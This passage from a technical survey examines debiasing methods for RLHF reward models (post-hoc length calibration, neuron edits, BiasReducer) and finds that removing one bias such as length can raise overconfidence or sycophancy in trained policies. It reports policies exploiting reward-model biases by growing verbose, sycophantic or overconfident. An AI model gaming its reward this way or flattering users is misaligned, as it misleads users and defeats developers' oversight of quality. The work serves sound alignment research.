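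The proof changes only the starting policy and keeps the test answers, the reward model, the correction and the true reward the same. Scores on the test answers don't depend on the starting policy, so they stay the same, but the trained policy changes because it inherits the starting policy's correlations. With the weights from the example above, four starting policies lead to four different outcomes when the developer removes the length bonus.

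| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The theorem assumes that training reaches the ideal KL-penalised policy and that the test answers can come from somewhere other than the starting policy, as they do in standard benchmarks. These assumptions are mild, but the theorem shows only that such starting policies exist. It doesn't show whether the ones developers use differ this much.

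A developer can also avoid the problem by sampling the test answers from the starting policy. With enough answers and a measure of their true quality, the developer could estimate the outcome without training anything, by reweighting the answers by $e^{r/\beta}$ as Aouad and colleagues did.

Some evidence suggests that the problem matters in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Ivison and colleagues in which training with the reward model that scored highest on RewardBench produced the weakest policy.

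Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure changes in the spread of the scores, even when the starting policy is fixed. Fein and colleagues' corrections narrowed the spread, but a correction can also widen it. Suppose the score gives length a weight of 0.5 and confidence and quality a weight of 1 each, and length has a correlation of −0.6 with confidence and −0.4 with quality. Removing the length term raises the variance of the score from 1.25 to 2. If $\beta$ stays the same, this has an effect similar to lowering $\beta$ by a fifth.

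### Measuring the trained policy

A companion theorem gives measurements sufficient to determine the outcome. The developer trains one policy on the original score and another on the corrected score, then compares the average true quality and the average level of every biased feature in their answers. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, since these averages define the six outcomes.

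Its assumptions are much harder to satisfy. The developer needs to know true quality, and if that were easy to measure, there would be little need for a reward model. The list of biased features must also be complete, because a feature that nobody measures can change unnoticed. Lamparth and colleagues accept that a good result certifies only "no substitution within the measured panel".

The features must also be able to vary separately, and some can't. A two-word answer has no room for ten exclamation marks, for example. Finally, the theorem uses averages, so it would miss a policy that became more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones.

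As a practical compromise, Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model on at least two starting policies, using best-of-N sampling or a short training run. They also recommend that developers report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside accuracy. None of the 30 papers on bias correction that they surveyed reported enough to establish a clean success. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, counting the researchers' own re-tests. Twelve others showed quality improving under optimisation, but these papers did not track the other biased features. The remaining 13 did not measure the quality of an optimised policy.

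### Subtracting the usual score for each length

One of the re-tested methods, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), needs no retraining or new labels. It treats every score as the sum of an answer's true reward and a bonus that depends only on length. To estimate the bonus at a given length, it fits a line through the scores of answers of about that length, giving the most weight to the closest, then refits the line with less weight on outliers. It subtracts the fitted value from the score.

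Suppose 100-word answers score 1 on average and 400-word answers score 3. If we correct for length by subtracting these averages, a 100-word answer that scored 2 gets a corrected score of 1, and a 400-word answer that scored 3.5 gets 0.5, so the shorter answer now ranks higher.

The method recovers the true reward only if the bonus changes gradually with length and there are enough answers near every length. It also assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length, which is more doubtful. If longer answers are better on average, the method also subtracts credit that they deserve.

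Huang and colleagues reported that the correction raised RewardBench scores by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. It also brought the models' rankings of 184 chatbots closer to those of GPT-4 and human voters. Policies trained with DPO on the corrected scores had higher length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on a single processor.

### What the re-test found

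The method fits one curve to answers from many prompts, which can create a new bias. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words that both score 1, and another has answers of 300 and 400 words that both score 3. The reward model has no preference for length within either prompt. But a straight line fitted to all four scores rises by 0.8 points per 100 words. Subtracting that line removes the overall correlation with length, while leaving the longer answer to each prompt 0.8 points behind the shorter one.

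Lamparth and colleagues found something similar when they applied the correction to five reward models. On AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation between score and length, pooled across prompts, fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But within prompts, the four newer models all ended up with negative correlations, three of them stronger than before. On GSM8K, all five models ended up with positive correlations, and those of the four newer models were stronger than before.

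They also tested this correction and Fein and colleagues' linear probes under best-of-N sampling. With the correction, length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval fell in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on GSM8K dropped by 3.6 points in one. Two of the declines were larger than the margin of error. The linear probes did better, improving the selected answers for four of the five reward models. The re-test didn't measure confidence or sycophancy, so either overcorrection or substitution could explain the declines.

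### Fixing the neurons that track style

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, try to remove five reward model biases at once. These concern an answer's length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and word overlap with the prompt. Using 500 examples from RewardBench, they find the neurons most strongly correlated with each feature. When the model scores a new answer, they set those neurons to their median values. The neurons then have the same values for every answer, so any difference in score has to come from the rest of the network.

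The causal argument assumes that those neurons represent little besides style, but the researchers select them by correlation. If a neuron responds to both length and thoroughness, editing it would remove both signals. The edit changes fewer than 2% of the neurons, which limits this risk.

Shinoda and colleagues compared their method with Huang and colleagues' method on two reward models, GRM with 2 billion parameters and FsfairX with 7 billion. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench, where the wrong answer in the hard comparisons has the more elaborate style.

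| Reward model | Correction | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, 2B | None | 86.7 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| GRM, 2B | Length calibration | 69.5 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| GRM, 2B | Neuron edit | 86.2 | 47.6 | 68.6 |
| FsfairX, 7B | None | 88.4 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX, 7B | Length calibration | 59.6 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX, 7B | Neuron edit | 89.0 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

Length calibration almost closed GRM's gap between easy and hard comparisons. For FsfairX, it replaced a 39-point gap in favour of elaborate answers with a 20-point gap in favour of plain ones. FsfairX's overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that number would have missed the reversal.

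The neuron edit avoids this trade-off mainly by changing very little, but it still seems to help in training. Shinoda and colleagues had the reward models label 60,000 sets of answers, then used DPO to train a Llama policy and a Gemma policy on the labels. In all four combinations of reward model and policy, the edit raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval by 0.4 to 4.4 points. The policies' answers stayed about the same length, and scores on another benchmark, MT-Bench, rose in two cases and fell in two.

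The Llama policy trained on labels from the edited 2-billion-parameter reward model had a length-adjusted win rate of 41.9%, compared with 40.6% for one trained on labels from the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM. INF-ORM was more accurate on both reward-model benchmarks, so this is another case where the reward model with higher benchmark accuracy did not produce the policy with the higher win rate. The two reward models were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

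### Choosing the correction for each dataset

BiasReducer, the method from Liu and colleagues, edits only the final layer of the reward model and can target seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. It trains a small encoder with one signal for each feature, using natural differences between answers and, for most features, rewrites that add or remove the feature. Each edit makes the score depend less on the direction in the model's internal state that varies with that feature's signal. For a new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the features by how strongly the scores vary with each one and how much each edit would change the scores. It then combines up to four edits, as long as accuracy on ordinary preference pairs drops by no more than two points.

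On average, accuracy rose by 18.0 points on a set of Chatbot Arena pairs and by 6.9 points on a benchmark of rewritten answers. The first gain is less impressive than it looks because Liu and colleagues kept only Arena pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer, so a reward model that always chose the shorter one would score 100%. The hard comparisons in RM-Bench have the same weakness, as the length-calibrated FsfairX's score of 80.1% showed. The limit on lost accuracy gives some protection against overcorrection, but testing pairs where the longer answer deserved to win would be more convincing.

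The policy results are better evidence. Liu and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO, one with the original 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model and one with the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged both policies' answers to 100 new prompts.

| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Needlessly verbose (%) | Sycophantic (%) | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | Before training | 4.24 | 53 | 6 | 274 |
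| Qwen3, 4B | Original | 4.29 | 74 | 8 | 331 |
| Qwen3, 4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58 | 4 | 285 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Before training | 3.85 | 66 | 6 | 301 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Original | 4.02 | 70 | 11 | 318 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55 | 3 | 291 |

Answers got shorter without becoming more sycophantic or losing quality, so these results show no sign of the trade-off that Lamparth and colleagues found. But each sycophancy figure rests on only a handful of answers, and the method can edit sycophancy, so that feature may have been targeted too. Liu and colleagues also had the judge check whether each answer was more confident than its evidence allowed. Overconfidence is the feature most likely to reveal the same trade-off, but they don't report those results.

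Shinoda and colleagues recorded the length of their policies' answers and tested quality and truthfulness, but their benchmarks don't track stated confidence or agreement with the user. Both methods may well have worked without increasing either. Checking this would take little extra work, since the trained policies already exist.

### Changing a penalty and changing the model size

Lamparth and colleagues varied a penalty but kept the sizes of the reward model and the policy fixed, so their experiment is not evidence that a larger reward model would have less length bias but more overconfidence. Whether increasing scale shifts bias from one feature to another remains largely untested.

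Scaling could have the same effect. If a larger reward model gives length less weight and changes nothing else, the example with three features applies exactly, and confidence rises. But a larger model may also measure quality better. If the weight on length falls from 1 to 0 while the weight on quality rises from 1 to 1.5, average quality increases from 1.3 to 1.5, but confidence still doubles. If the weight on confidence also halves, confidence stays at 0.5 and the change is a clear success.

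Fein and colleagues' two Qwen reward models fit the last case best. The larger one penalised hedging less and less often favoured answers that agreed with wrong suggestions, but its length bias hardly changed. Those results come from fixed sets of answers, and a policy in training might behave differently. A direct test would train the same starting policy against each size of Skywork's Qwen3 reward models, with no length penalty, and record the length, stated confidence, sycophancy and accuracy of its answers.
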